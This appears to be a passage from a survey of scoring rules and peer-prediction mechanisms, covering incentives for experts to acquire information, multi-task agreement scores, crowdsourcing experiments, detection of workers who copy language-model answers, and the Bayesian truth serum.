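When the prior is not one half, the two sides of the bet have to pay different amounts. Suppose only 20% of sites hold ore. A geologist paid for naming the likelier outcome would say "no ore" and win 80% of the time without a survey. Even a survey that pointed to ore would raise her belief only to 0.5, so she would never have a reason to change her answer. Under one version of the V-shaped rule, a report above 0.2 earns 1 if there is ore and 0.375 if there is not, while a report below 0.2 earns 0 if there is ore and 0.625 if there is not. Without a survey, she expects 0.5 from either report. The rule pays most for correctly predicting the rarer outcome, and Li and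 colleagues point out that in peer grading it would reward students for spotting uncommon mistakes. Here the survey adds only 0.12 to her expected pay. No other proper rule with the same limits can add more, so if the survey costs 0.2, the company cannot get her to buy it without raising the maximum payment.

### What the V-shaped rule gives up

Like any payment for naming the more likely outcome, the bet is proper but not strictly proper, since a geologist who believes the probability is 0.8 expects the same payment from any report above 0.5. If the survey has only two possible results and the company knows how accurate it is, the company loses no information, because any report above 0.5 must come from a belief of 0.8. If the survey could return strong or weak evidence, the company could not tell a belief of 0.95 from one of 0.55. A geologist who skipped the survey could announce 0.9 without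 lowering her expected payment, and the company might mistake her guess for a finding.

Li and colleagues note that a slight change to the V makes the rule strictly proper and leaves the incentive to learn almost as strong. For example, the company could pay nine tenths of the bet plus one tenth of the Brier reward. The survey would then add 0.279 to her expected reward, and it remains worth its cost until the Brier share reaches about 47%. The incentive to report the exact number stays weak, though. With a one-tenth Brier share, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers her expected reward by 0.001.

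The principal can use the Brier reward without knowing the prior. According to Li and colleagues, if the best rule gives a gain of c, the Brier reward gives at least c². The geologist's case is the worst possible, because the best rule gives 0.3 and the Brier reward gives only 0.3², or 0.09. The relative loss is greater for weaker signals. For a survey that is right 60% of the time, the bet adds 0.1 and the Brier reward adds 0.01. But any rule that the principal fixes without knowing the prior has a similar weakness, because it can guarantee a gain of at most 32c².

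A principal with a rough idea of the prior can still use the V. If its estimate is off by ε, the incentive falls by at most 3ε. Suppose the true prior is 0.5. If the company puts the V's point at 0.55, the survey adds 0.23 and the geologist still buys it. If the company puts the point at 0.6, the survey adds only 0.17, which is too little for her to buy it.

### Rewards for precision

The geologist either buys a whole survey or does nothing, but other experts can always learn a little more, so the principal has to consider how much they will learn. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studied a forecaster who estimates an uncertain quantity and can refine the estimate at a constant cost per unit of precision. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The principal can check neither the precision nor the cost.

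Suppose the principal sets a penalty of k times the squared error. A forecaster with precision τ then expects to lose k/τ beyond what chance makes unavoidable, and she pays cτ for her research. Her total is smallest at τ = √(k/c), so the principal has to quadruple the penalty to double the precision. If the principal does not know c, it does not know how much precision a given penalty will produce. Osband compared two remedies for this, self-screening (in which forecasters reveal their expertise through the contracts they choose) and competition between forecasters, and found that competition tended to be much more valuable.

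In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) asked which scoring rule produces the smallest errors. In their model, an expert must state the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. She starts out thinking every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and today she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. After n flips with k heads, her probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

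If p is the coin's true bias and n is large, one more flip typically moves her belief by about √(p(1 − p))/n. Because the curve G bends upward, this raises her expected score by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²), where G″ is the curvature. She stops flipping when the gain falls to c, which happens after about √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c)) flips. The typical error after n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n), so her error when she stops is roughly proportional to the fourth root of c. If flips become sixteen times cheaper, she makes four times as many and halves her error.

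Averaging over all possible coins gives what Neyman and colleagues call the incentivization index:

∫ (x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(1/4) dx, from 0 to 1

When c is small, the expected error is proportional to this index, so lower is better. To compare rules fairly, they scaled each one so that an expert who never flips expects 0 and one who knows the bias exactly expects 1 on average. The lowest possible index is 0.253, compared with 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.296 for the spherical score. Expected errors are thus about 3% larger than the minimum with the log score and about 10% larger with the Brier score.

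These differences are small compared with the geologist's case, where changing the rule more than tripled the incentive. An expert who can buy information in tiny amounts responds to a weaker incentive by buying somewhat less, whereas the geologist buys nothing. The fourth root also reduces the effect of any change in curvature.

The ranking depends on how the principal measures error. The figures above use the average absolute error, and the best rule for that measure bends even more sharply near 0 and 1 than the log score does. If the principal cares about the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight, the log score is nearly optimal, and for the sixteenth power the Brier score is nearly optimal. A V-shaped rule would do badly on all of these measures, because after five heads in a row only a long run of tails could change the expert's bet, so she would have little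 reason to keep flipping to learn whether the bias is 0.7 or 0.95.

Neyman and colleagues proved their result for very small c, but in their simulations it also held qualitatively for larger c. They compare the coin to ensemble weather forecasting, in which meteorologists run a model 5 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. If 60% of the runs produce rain, the forecast is roughly a 60% chance of rain, and each run takes computing time. Under a strictly proper rule, every extra flip raises the expected score a little. A program whose objective ignores computing time would therefore keep flipping until it hit an outside limit, and the choice among strictly proper rules would hardly matter.

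### Several questions and several kinds of effort

One piece of work often bears on many questions. Suppose a student grades an essay against ten yes-or-no criteria, each with a prior of 0.5. Reading the essay reveals the answer to only one of them, and she can't predict which. If the instructor averages ten V-shaped scores, reading raises her expected score by only 0.05. If she may choose which criterion the instructor scores, reading raises it by 0.5. Li and colleagues proved that the best rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive, even when the answers are correlated. Averaging separate scores can fall short of that maximum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of criteria.

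*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) considers a student choosing which of several tasks to work on. Working on a task takes effort worth c points and reveals its answer with probability p. Without the answer, the student can only guess, with even odds of being right. For one task, the maximum score must be at least 2c/p to make the work worthwhile. The geologist's survey fits this formula, because being right 80% of the time is like learning the truth 60% of the time and guessing otherwise. With c = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the formula again gives 0.67.

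With many tasks and a fixed maximum grade, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Hartline and colleagues therefore analyzed two simple rules. The first adds up the task scores and cuts off the total at the limits of the grade. This works when there are many tasks that take little effort relative to their chance of success, because the total then rarely reaches the limits. The second gives full marks to a student who answers at least one question and gets all her answers right. It suits hard tasks that seldom yield an answer.

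The better of the two rules always achieves at least 1/1091 of the best possible value, so the loss doesn't grow without limit as tasks are added. But this bound is too loose to predict much about how the rules would perform in a classroom. If the maximum score is made eleven times larger, the first rule achieves at least as much as an instructor who could see exactly what each student had worked on. These results assume that the instructor knows how much effort each task takes and its chance of success.

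### When the principal does not know the cost or the quality

If the company has a fixed maximum payment of 1, it can choose the V-shaped rule without knowing the cost of the survey. The geologist will buy the survey at any cost up to 0.3, and no other rule gives a higher limit. Not knowing the cost matters when the company wants to save money. Suppose it thinks any cost between 0 and 0.3 is equally likely, and a survey is worth 0.8 to it. A maximum payment of 1 would always get the survey done, but the company does best to offer a maximum of 0.5, which gets it done half the time. If the survey were worth less than 0.5, the company would do best to offer nothing, even though the average cost is 0.15, because a geologist who has learned nothing still collects half the maximum payment on average.

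If the company doesn't know how accurate the survey is, the V-shaped rule is still the best one, but the company can't tell whether the incentive is large enough or how much to trust the report. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (Chen and Yu, 2021) is about a principal who knows only a set of signals that the agent might have, and wants the rule that gives the strongest incentive in the worst case. Chen and Yu found that the Brier and log scores are each optimal in some settings. The log score can qualify because they limit the expected payment. It has no lower bound, so it can't satisfy a limit on every single payment.

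The geologist's attitude to risk may also be unknown. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) extends the theorem of Li and colleagues to agents with exponential utility, whose dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. For a yes-or-no event, there is still an optimal rule that splits reports at the prior, but the payments now depend on how risk-averse the agent is. When the prior is 0.5, the original bet remains optimal, though the strength of its incentive changes. A geologist who values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 0.38 will pay up to 0.32 for the survey, slightly more than a risk-neutral one, because the survey makes her income safer. One who values the same gamble at 0.14 will pay only up to 0.18, because the survey still leaves a 20% chance of getting nothing, and she gives that possibility a lot of weight.

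A company that hires the same geologist repeatedly can learn what a survey costs her. It could start with a small prize for a correct call and raise the prize from site to site. She would begin buying surveys when the prize reached 0.67. If her success rate then rose from 50% to 80%, the company could calculate that a survey costs her 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.2.

*Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into an algorithm for agents with several levels of effort. The algorithm estimates from past reports how informative each level is. To find the difference in cost between two levels, it mixes a rule that induces one with a rule that induces the other, and searches for the mixture at which the agent switches. Over T rounds, the principal's total shortfall, compared with using the best rule from the start, grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3).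 Reducing the guaranteed average shortfall per round tenfold therefore takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

The guarantee requires the principal to see how much effort the agent chose, and the mining company cannot. It also requires the agent to think only about the current round. A geologist who expected more work from the company might turn down profitable surveys for a while to make her costs look higher. The principal also needs to start with a known rule for inducing each level of effort. Chen and colleagues proved that without such rules, any algorithm will in some cases lose a fixed amount per round indefinitely, because the rules that induce the right effort can be arbitrarily hard to find.

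### Tests on real graders

Most of these results have not been tested directly. Hartline and colleagues explain that mechanisms are harder to evaluate than ordinary algorithms because researchers cannot tell from stored data how people would respond to a new rule. They do report that work on V-shaped rules began after the quadratic rule gave peer graders too little incentive to make an effort. In November 2026, Liu and Saona reviewed more than a dozen models of paying for costly information, but they described no experiment in which people or AI systems chose whether to buy it.

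*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test on real graders. It applied proper scoring rules to written peer reviews. A language model turned the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then recorded whether each student's review agreed with a point, disagreed with it or didn't mention it, and the scoring rule treated silence as a report of the prior. Lu and colleagues chose the scores for each point so that the total came as close as possible to the instructor's grade for the review, while keeping the rule proper. The resulting scores matched the instructors' grades better than those from an earlier method built from V-shaped rules. This suggests that the rule with the strongest incentive in theory may not reward what teachers value in a review. But the comparison measured only agreement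 with the grades, so it doesn't show whether either rule would make students read more carefully.

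## Reviewers paid by comparison with other reviewers

A mining company can score its geologist once it drills, but a website that collects product reviews rarely learns the right answer. Whether a restaurant is pleasant is a matter of taste, and only a blender's owners know how often it breaks down. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying each reviewer by comparing her review with another reviewer's. They called this the peer-prediction method, and researchers now use the name for any scheme that scores a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports, without using ground truth.

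### Turning a rating into a prediction

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each customer independently gets the right impression 80% of the time. The website and the customers all know these numbers. The website handles Ann's review in four steps:

1. Ann reports her impression, "good" or "bad".
2. The website picks another reviewer, Ben.
3. It works out how likely Ben is to say "good", given Ann's report and assuming that both are honest. If Ann said "good", the probability is 0.68, as it was for the two inspectors examining the same machine. If she said "bad", it is 0.32.
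4. It scores that probability with a strictly proper rule, using Ben's actual review as the outcome.

Ann submits one of two predictions through her choice of rating, without stating a probability herself. If she liked the product and thinks Ben is honest, she believes he will say "good" with probability 0.68. Rating the product "good" submits that prediction, for an expected Brier reward of −0.68 × 0.32, or about −0.218. Rating it "bad" submits 0.32, for an expected reward of about −0.347. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. The argument works for any strictly proper rule, provided that different impressions lead to different predictions. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and show that it fails only by coincidence.

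Paying for matching reviews would fail when one answer is much more common, as it did for the inspectors when nine machines in ten were sound. Miller and colleagues expect this problem with eBay sellers who have excellent records. Under their method, if nine products in ten are good, a rating of "bad" counts as a prediction of 0.62 and a rating of "good" as a prediction of 0.78. After a bad experience, Ann's own estimate is 0.62, so she should say "bad", although lying would now reduce her expected payment by only 0.03.

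The method can also reward effort. In the original example, if Ann hasn't tried the product, she thinks Ben is as likely to say "good" as "bad", and either rating earns her −0.282 on average. Trying it and reporting honestly earns her 0.065 more on average. If trying it costs her 0.2, the website has to multiply the score by a little over three to cover that cost.

The website needs to know the prior and the reviewers' accuracy, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past ratings. The reviewers have to accept those estimates too. If Ann has reason to think the product line is worse than its history suggests, she may distort her rating to bring the website's prediction closer to her own. Miller and colleagues would let her report such beliefs separately, preferably before she tries the product. They also describe an economist on a mixed review panel who can guess what the computer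 scientists will think of a proposal. If the panel asks only for her own opinion, she may shift it towards theirs, so Miller and colleagues suggest asking her how good the proposal is from each discipline's point of view.

### Why everyone saying "good" pays more

Suppose that all the customers say "good" without trying the product. Each submits a prediction of 0.68, and the outcome is always "good", so each earns −(1 − 0.68)², or about −0.102. This loss is less than half the −0.218 from honest reporting, and the customers avoid the effort of trying the product. A customer who switched to "bad" alone would earn −0.462, so nobody gains by switching. Always saying "good" is therefore an equilibrium, and the website pays for reviews that contain no information about the product.

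A different scoring rule would not solve this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two reviewers, one product and two possible ratings. They showed that any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. When impressions are positively correlated, the website can make honesty strictly best only by paying Ann more for agreeing with Ben than for disagreeing, whichever rating he gives. Honest reviewers sometimes disagree, so their average pay is below the larger of the two payments for agreement. They would collect that larger payment every time if both always gave the rating that earns it.

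Miller and colleagues considered collusion. The website can subtract another reviewer's score from Ann's, so that all payments add up to zero and the reviewers can't all gain together. In the example, honesty and unanimous praise would then both earn zero on average. But unanimous praise would still be an equilibrium, and it would take less work than honest reviewing.

With more reviewers, the website can discourage unanimity by paying most for near-agreement, as Jurca and Faltings showed in 2009. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues built such a payment table for four people choosing between two answers. A person who gives the first answer earns $1.50 if exactly two of the other three also give it, but only $0.15 if all three do. Four honest people earn $0.50 each on average, while four people who always give the same answer earn $0.15 each. Another table removes the unanimous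 equilibria but leaves equilibria in which three people always give one answer and the fourth always gives the other.

How well these payments encourage honesty depends on when the reviewers can coordinate. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) summarizes the results of Jurca and Faltings. If reviewers can coordinate only before they see the product, the website can usually make honesty the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same non-random strategy. If they can coordinate afterwards, other equilibria always exist, even when reviewers cannot pay one another.

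For two possible ratings, Kong and colleagues left the other equilibria in place but made all of them, including those with random reports, pay less than honesty. They did this by comparing each review with all the others and choosing the scoring rule carefully. The method works only if one rating is more common than the other. If both are equally common, as in Ann's case, reviewers who all swap "good" and "bad" produce the same statistical pattern as honest ones, so there is no way to distinguish the two groups from the reviews alone.

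### Comparing agreement across products

Most reviewers rate more than one product. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this to discourage reviewers from giving every product the same rating. The website pays Ann 1 if she and Ben agree about a product they have both reviewed. It then takes one of her reviews and one of his, for two different products, and subtracts 1 if those agree. Neither knows in advance which reviews the website will use for which purpose.

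| What the two reviewers do | Agreement on the same product | Agreement on different products | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

No strategy earns more than honesty, and the only other strategy that earns as much is for both reviewers to reverse all their answers. Shnayder and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the reviewers would have to coordinate and would gain nothing.

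The website no longer needs to know the prior. Suppose again that nine products in ten are good and that Ann has had a bad experience. She expects Ben to say "bad" about this product with probability 38%, but he says "bad" about only 26% of all products. If she says "bad", she is therefore 12 percentage points more likely to agree with him than by chance, and if she says "good", she is 12 points less likely. She should say "bad" even though she thinks Ben probably said "good".

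In exchange, the products have to be interchangeable before anyone tries them. If Ann and Ben could tell blenders from toasters at a glance and decided together to praise only the blenders, their reviews would match more often on the same product than on different ones, even if they had tried none of them. The website also has to know that honest impressions are positively correlated.

### Labels that resemble one another

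With more than two possible answers, workers can sometimes raise their scores by merging two of them. Suppose workers label photographs "ape", "monkey" or "leopard". Half the photographs show leopards, which everyone recognizes. Each worker thinks half of the remaining photographs show apes and half show monkeys, and two workers looking at the same one of these agree 60% of the time. If they report honestly, they agree on 80% of shared photographs and 37.5% of pairs of different photographs, and their score is the difference, 0.425. If they all report "ape" for monkeys too, they agree on every shared photograph and on half of the pairs of different photographs, so their score rises to 0.5.

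Shnayder and colleagues proved that the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule is safe when seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely to come from a peer. That condition fails here, because a worker who sees an ape has more reason to expect "monkey" from her peer. Grades have the same problem, because an essay that one student gives 2 out of 5 is more likely than the average essay to get 3 from another. In 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions, the condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

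The correlated agreement mechanism changes what counts as agreement. For each pair of labels, the designer takes the probability that two honest workers give that pair to the same photograph and subtracts the probability that they give it to two different ones. If the difference is positive, the pair counts as agreement. "Ape" and "monkey" now count as agreement, so honest workers earn 0.5 and gain nothing by merging the labels.

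Honest workers collect every positive difference in the table and none of the negative ones. The score from any other strategy is a sum of some of the same numbers, so it can't be higher. If one worker always gives the same label, the score is a sum of whole rows or columns, each of which adds up to zero. So no strategy pays more than honesty, and every strategy that ignores the photographs pays less, a property Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness.

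However, a worker who calls every monkey an ape still earns as much as an honest one, so the designer may never learn which photographs show monkeys. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that this tie is ruled out, and honesty is strictly best, if no two rows or columns of the table have the same pattern of signs. About half of the 104 course questions met this condition. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no design of this type that uses only the signs can do better. They also proved that for some patterns of correlation, even a designer who knew the exact probabilities could not make honesty pay strictly more than every other strategy.

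A designer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports on one half of the tasks and use them to score the other half. Workers might try to distort the estimates, but honest reports scored with the correct signs earn at least as much as any reports scored with any other signs. The estimates require a lot of data. According to Shnayder and colleagues, the number of tasks that guarantees a given margin of error grows with the cube of the number of labels, and halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts the mechanism to reward participants who jointly train a machine-learning model.

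### The determinant mechanism

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents a mechanism that doesn't estimate anything. It needs two tasks for each possible answer, so four for a yes-or-no question and ten for a five-star rating.

When there are four yes-or-no questions, the website divides them into two pairs. A pair scores 0 if either reviewer gave the same answer to both of its questions. Otherwise, it scores +1 if the reviewers agreed on both questions and −1 if they disagreed on both. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores. In Ann's example, honest reviewers average 0.18 on each pair, so their average payment is 0.18², or about 0.032.

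The number for each pair is the determinant of a table that counts how often each combination of answers occurred. If Ann misreports systematically, her strategy also has a determinant, between −1 and 1, which multiplies the average number for each pair. Since there are two pairs, her average payment is multiplied by the square of her strategy's determinant, so she keeps the full payment only if she reports honestly or reverses every answer. If she turns half of her bad impressions into "good", the determinant is 0.5 and she earns a quarter as much on average. If she always says "good", it is 0 and she earns nothing.

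This factor is the same whatever Ben does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for Ann, and strictly better than anything except reversal as long as Ben's answers contain some information. In the original peer-prediction method, honesty is best for Ann only if Ben is honest too. The reviewers also don't need a common prior. Kong assumes that the tasks are independent and look alike beforehand, and that each reviewer uses the same strategy for all of them. Honesty is also guaranteed to be dominant only if forming an impression takes no effort. If the other reviewers make no effort, comparing Ann's reports with theirs can't reward her for making one.

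The payments are also very noisy. Honest reviewers in the example earn +1 in about 6% of sets of four questions, −1 in about 2%, and nothing in the rest. Ann would need around 300 sets for her average payment to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 58 comparisons under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. The noise matters if she dislikes risk or needs a certain score to pass a course. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) therefore proposes a stronger guarantee, under which honesty improves the whole distribution of scores and not just the average. It focuses on mechanisms with simple scores because the guarantee requires them.

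### Paying for shared information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck found a common explanation for many of these designs. Mutual information measures how strongly two people's reports depend on each other. If Ann alters her impressions before reporting them, without knowing anything more about Ben's, she cannot strengthen that dependence. A website that pays her more when mutual information is higher therefore gives her no reason to alter them.

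There are several ways to measure how strongly paired reports depend on each other. The score of 0.18 is the total variation distance between the actual distribution of paired reports and the distribution if the reports were independent. The correlated agreement mechanism pays honest reviewers this amount in general. Kong's mechanism uses the determinant instead. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the mechanism of Kong and Schoenebeck allows any pattern of correlation between a finite number of signals, and reviewers earn strictly more by being honest than by using other strategies, under a technical condition on the prior. But Kong notes that if the website doesn't know the correlations, it needs an unlimited number of tasks for the exact guarantee.

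This account also shows a limit of the designs, which reward reviewers for any information they have in common, whether or not the principal wanted it. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by length. If half the essays are long and everyone can see which ones, students who grade by length always agree on the same essay and agree on different essays half the time, so they score 0.5. Students who read carefully and judge correctly 80% of the time score only 0.18. The guarantee holds only if careful reading scores higher than every such shortcut. A principal who suspects a shortcut can check some grades against ground truth.

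### What paid workers did

Gao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on how people choose among the equilibria of peer prediction. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to play a game with a Halloween story. Each player privately received a candy from a house that was equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the candies were M&M's and the rest gummy bears, or type B, where 70% were M&M's. A clown then asked the players which candy they had received and paid them according to their answers. The instructions told players they could claim either candy.

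Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Players each earned a $1 fee plus their average payment across all rounds, with payments ranging from $0.10 to $1.50. The researchers tested four peer-prediction payments on about 100 groups each. They inferred the players' strategies with a statistical model, and a simpler check of the claims gave almost the same results.

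| Payment rule | Honesty pays | Unanimous claims pay | Games ending with constant claims | Games ending in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's favored | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | 46% all M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Three players, equal payments | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% all gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5%, split three to one | none |
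| Four players, unanimity pays least | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

When the unanimous claims paid equally, players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately. Removing the reward for unanimity stopped players from coordinating on a single answer but did not make them honest. In the last treatment, only 16% of players were honest throughout, and players earned $0.57 on average, more than they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

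In a fifth treatment, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction can do harm when honest reporting takes no more effort than strategic reporting, because the payments encourage people to look for a strategy that pays more than telling the truth.

The comparison with flat pay does not isolate the effect of payment, because the players on flat pay were also alone and saw nobody else's claims. Kong and colleagues add that reporting a candy takes almost no effort, and that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real survey organizer would have good reason to tell them. The groups also stayed together for at least 20 rounds, so they had more chance to learn to coordinate than strangers who each review a product once. Still, the experiment shows that people can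 find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other. It did not test the multi-task rules, under which constant answers earn nothing.

Other evidence is more favorable. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Faltings, Pu and Tran in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. They point out that participants in that study had many possible answers, which makes coordination harder. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran an opinion-poll platform to compare peer prediction with prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, and found that the two could perform similarly.

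In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the online-course platform edX. They examined how much scores would vary, how strongly the mechanisms would reward effort, and what would happen if students coordinated on signals that carried little information. Because the simulations used existing grades, they could not show how students would change their grading once it affected their own marks.

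### Workers who hand the task to a language model

Crowd workers can easily agree without communicating by using the same language model. If several of them paste their questions into it, their answers will match closely, and an ordinary peer-prediction score may rank them above workers who did the job themselves. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a summarizing task. Answers to multiple-choice questions have no writing style that could reveal the use of a model.

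Zhang and colleagues modified correlated agreement to detect information that a language model doesn't have. The principal asks the model the same questions and groups them by its answers. Within each group, the principal compares workers' agreement on a shared question with their agreement on different questions, as before.

Suppose half the comments on a website are toxic, and workers and the model each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. If the comments aren't sorted by the model's answer, two workers who both copy the model score 0.5 and two honest ones score 0.18. Among the comments the model called toxic, the copiers always give the same answer, so their score falls to 0. The honest workers score about 0.115, because each notices things the model missed, so they still agree more often on the same comment than on different ones.

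Real models don't always give the same answer, so the principal's copy may not account for everything the cheaters share. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on two sets of human judgments. One contained workers' labels of 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and the other contained 10,461 comparisons between pairs of answers written by language models. Even after the sorting, the models' answers were correlated with each other and with the human ones. But when the principal and the cheater used the same model, two humans had more in common with each other than a human had with the model. In the comparison data, this was true only after sorting; before it, GPT-4 had more in common with the human labelers than two human experts had with each other.

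This protects against a worker who, on each question, either answers honestly or copies. It does not protect against a worker who forms her own opinion and then combines it with the model's answer, for example by saying "toxic" if either one is "toxic". Zhang and colleagues proved that such combinations can pay more than honesty if the principal's copy leaves some of the cheaters' correlation unexplained. They consider this behavior unlikely, because a worker who has formed her own opinion has already done the work that cheating would have saved.

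The datasets did not identify real cheaters, so the researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated ones, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often a randomly chosen original worker would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is no better than guessing. On the comparison data, the new score achieved 85% and ordinary correlated agreement achieved 70%. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, they achieved at most 77% and 43%, respectively. On the three labeling tasks, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

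The model's answers to half the questions were usually enough for the principal to beat ordinary correlated agreement. But the principal has to guess which model the cheaters used, because a different model's answers account for less of what the cheaters' answers have in common. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several candidate models and keeping the lowest score. Older statistical methods often did better when the cheaters didn't use language models at all. These methods also work well when each cheater uses a different model, because such cheaters look like outliers.

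The five models are now several generations old, so a principal would have to repeat the comparison with current ones before relying on it. The method also assumes that people notice something relevant that the model does not. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, what human workers still have in common after the sorting may no longer reflect the truth, and the score could reward workers for making the same mistakes.

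## The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

The original form of peer prediction requires the website to know how common each impression is and how closely one customer's impression correlates with another's. Survey organizers often know neither. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which gets this information from the respondents. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

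### How the serum scores an answer

Let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, which is an average taken on the logarithms. A respondent who gave answer k and predicted shares y₁, y₂ and so on scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The first term, the information score, is positive when her answer is more common than predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. It amounts to applying the log score to her prediction, with the other respondents' answers as the outcomes. The organizer chooses the positive weight α.

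Suppose the question is whether a psychologist has ever stopped collecting data early because she already had the result she wanted. Everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of psychologists have done this, and considers the two equally likely. A psychologist who has done it takes her own case as evidence. She puts the chance of the higher figure at 3/4, and predicts that 50% will say "yes". One who hasn't done it puts that chance at 1/3 and predicts 33%. If a large number of them answer honestly, the information scores are as follows:

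| True share | Average prediction of "yes" | Average prediction of "no" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 56% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | 36% | 63% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

A psychologist who has done it expects to score 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, by admitting it and −0.19 by denying it. One who hasn't expects 0.05 by denying it and −0.28 by falsely admitting it. Honest answers score higher only on average. If the true share is 60%, every honest "no" scores −0.34.

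The scores come out this way because people who have done something expect it to be more common than other people do. The psychologist who has stopped early expects 50% to say "yes", but she expects the average prediction to be only about 41%, since it includes the lower predictions of people who have never done it. Her colleague who has never stopped early expects 67% to say "no" and the average prediction for "no" to be about 61%. Each therefore expects her own answer to be surprisingly common.

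This argument requires the respondents to share a common prior, although the organizer no longer has to know it. The two psychologists' estimates of the share may differ only because their own histories differ. Suppose one who has stopped early expects 50% to say "yes", but thinks that a recent scandal will lead her colleagues to predict 80%. She then expects "yes" to score about ln(0.5/0.8), or −0.47, and "no" to score about ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, so she should falsely answer "no".

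The argument also needs many respondents, because in a small group each respondent's own answer changes the share it is scored against. If only three psychologists respond and α is 1, one who has never stopped early expects a score of −0.07 from an honest "no" and +0.08 from a false "yes". In this example, honesty becomes the better choice again with six respondents. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the number of respondents needed depends on the prior, so an organizer who doesn't know the prior can't tell whether the group is large enough.

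When α is 1, the respondents' scores add up to zero whatever they report. A group therefore can't raise its total by agreeing on an answer, as Ann and Ben could by praising every product, but it doesn't lose anything by agreeing either. If every psychologist denies stopping early and predicts that everyone will deny it, they all score zero, which is also the average score in an honest group. Respondents who would be embarrassed by the truth have a reason beyond the scores to prefer that everyone deny it, and the serum does not offset that reason. As in other forms of peer prediction, a group in which everyone reverses their answer also earns as much as an honest one.

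### A version for three people

Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a robust version of the serum in 2012 for yes-or-no questions in small groups. It collects the same two reports. Suppose the respondents are Clara, Tom and Ruth, and that Tom has never stopped early, so he predicts a "yes" share of 1/3. The organizer scores Clara in four steps:

1. Start from Tom's prediction, 1/3.
2. Move it up if Clara said "yes" and down by the same distance if she said "no". The distance is the largest that keeps both results between 0 and 1, so here the result is 2/3 or 0.
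3. Score the result with the Brier rule, using Ruth's answer as the outcome.
4. Add a Brier score for Clara's own prediction, again using Ruth's answer.

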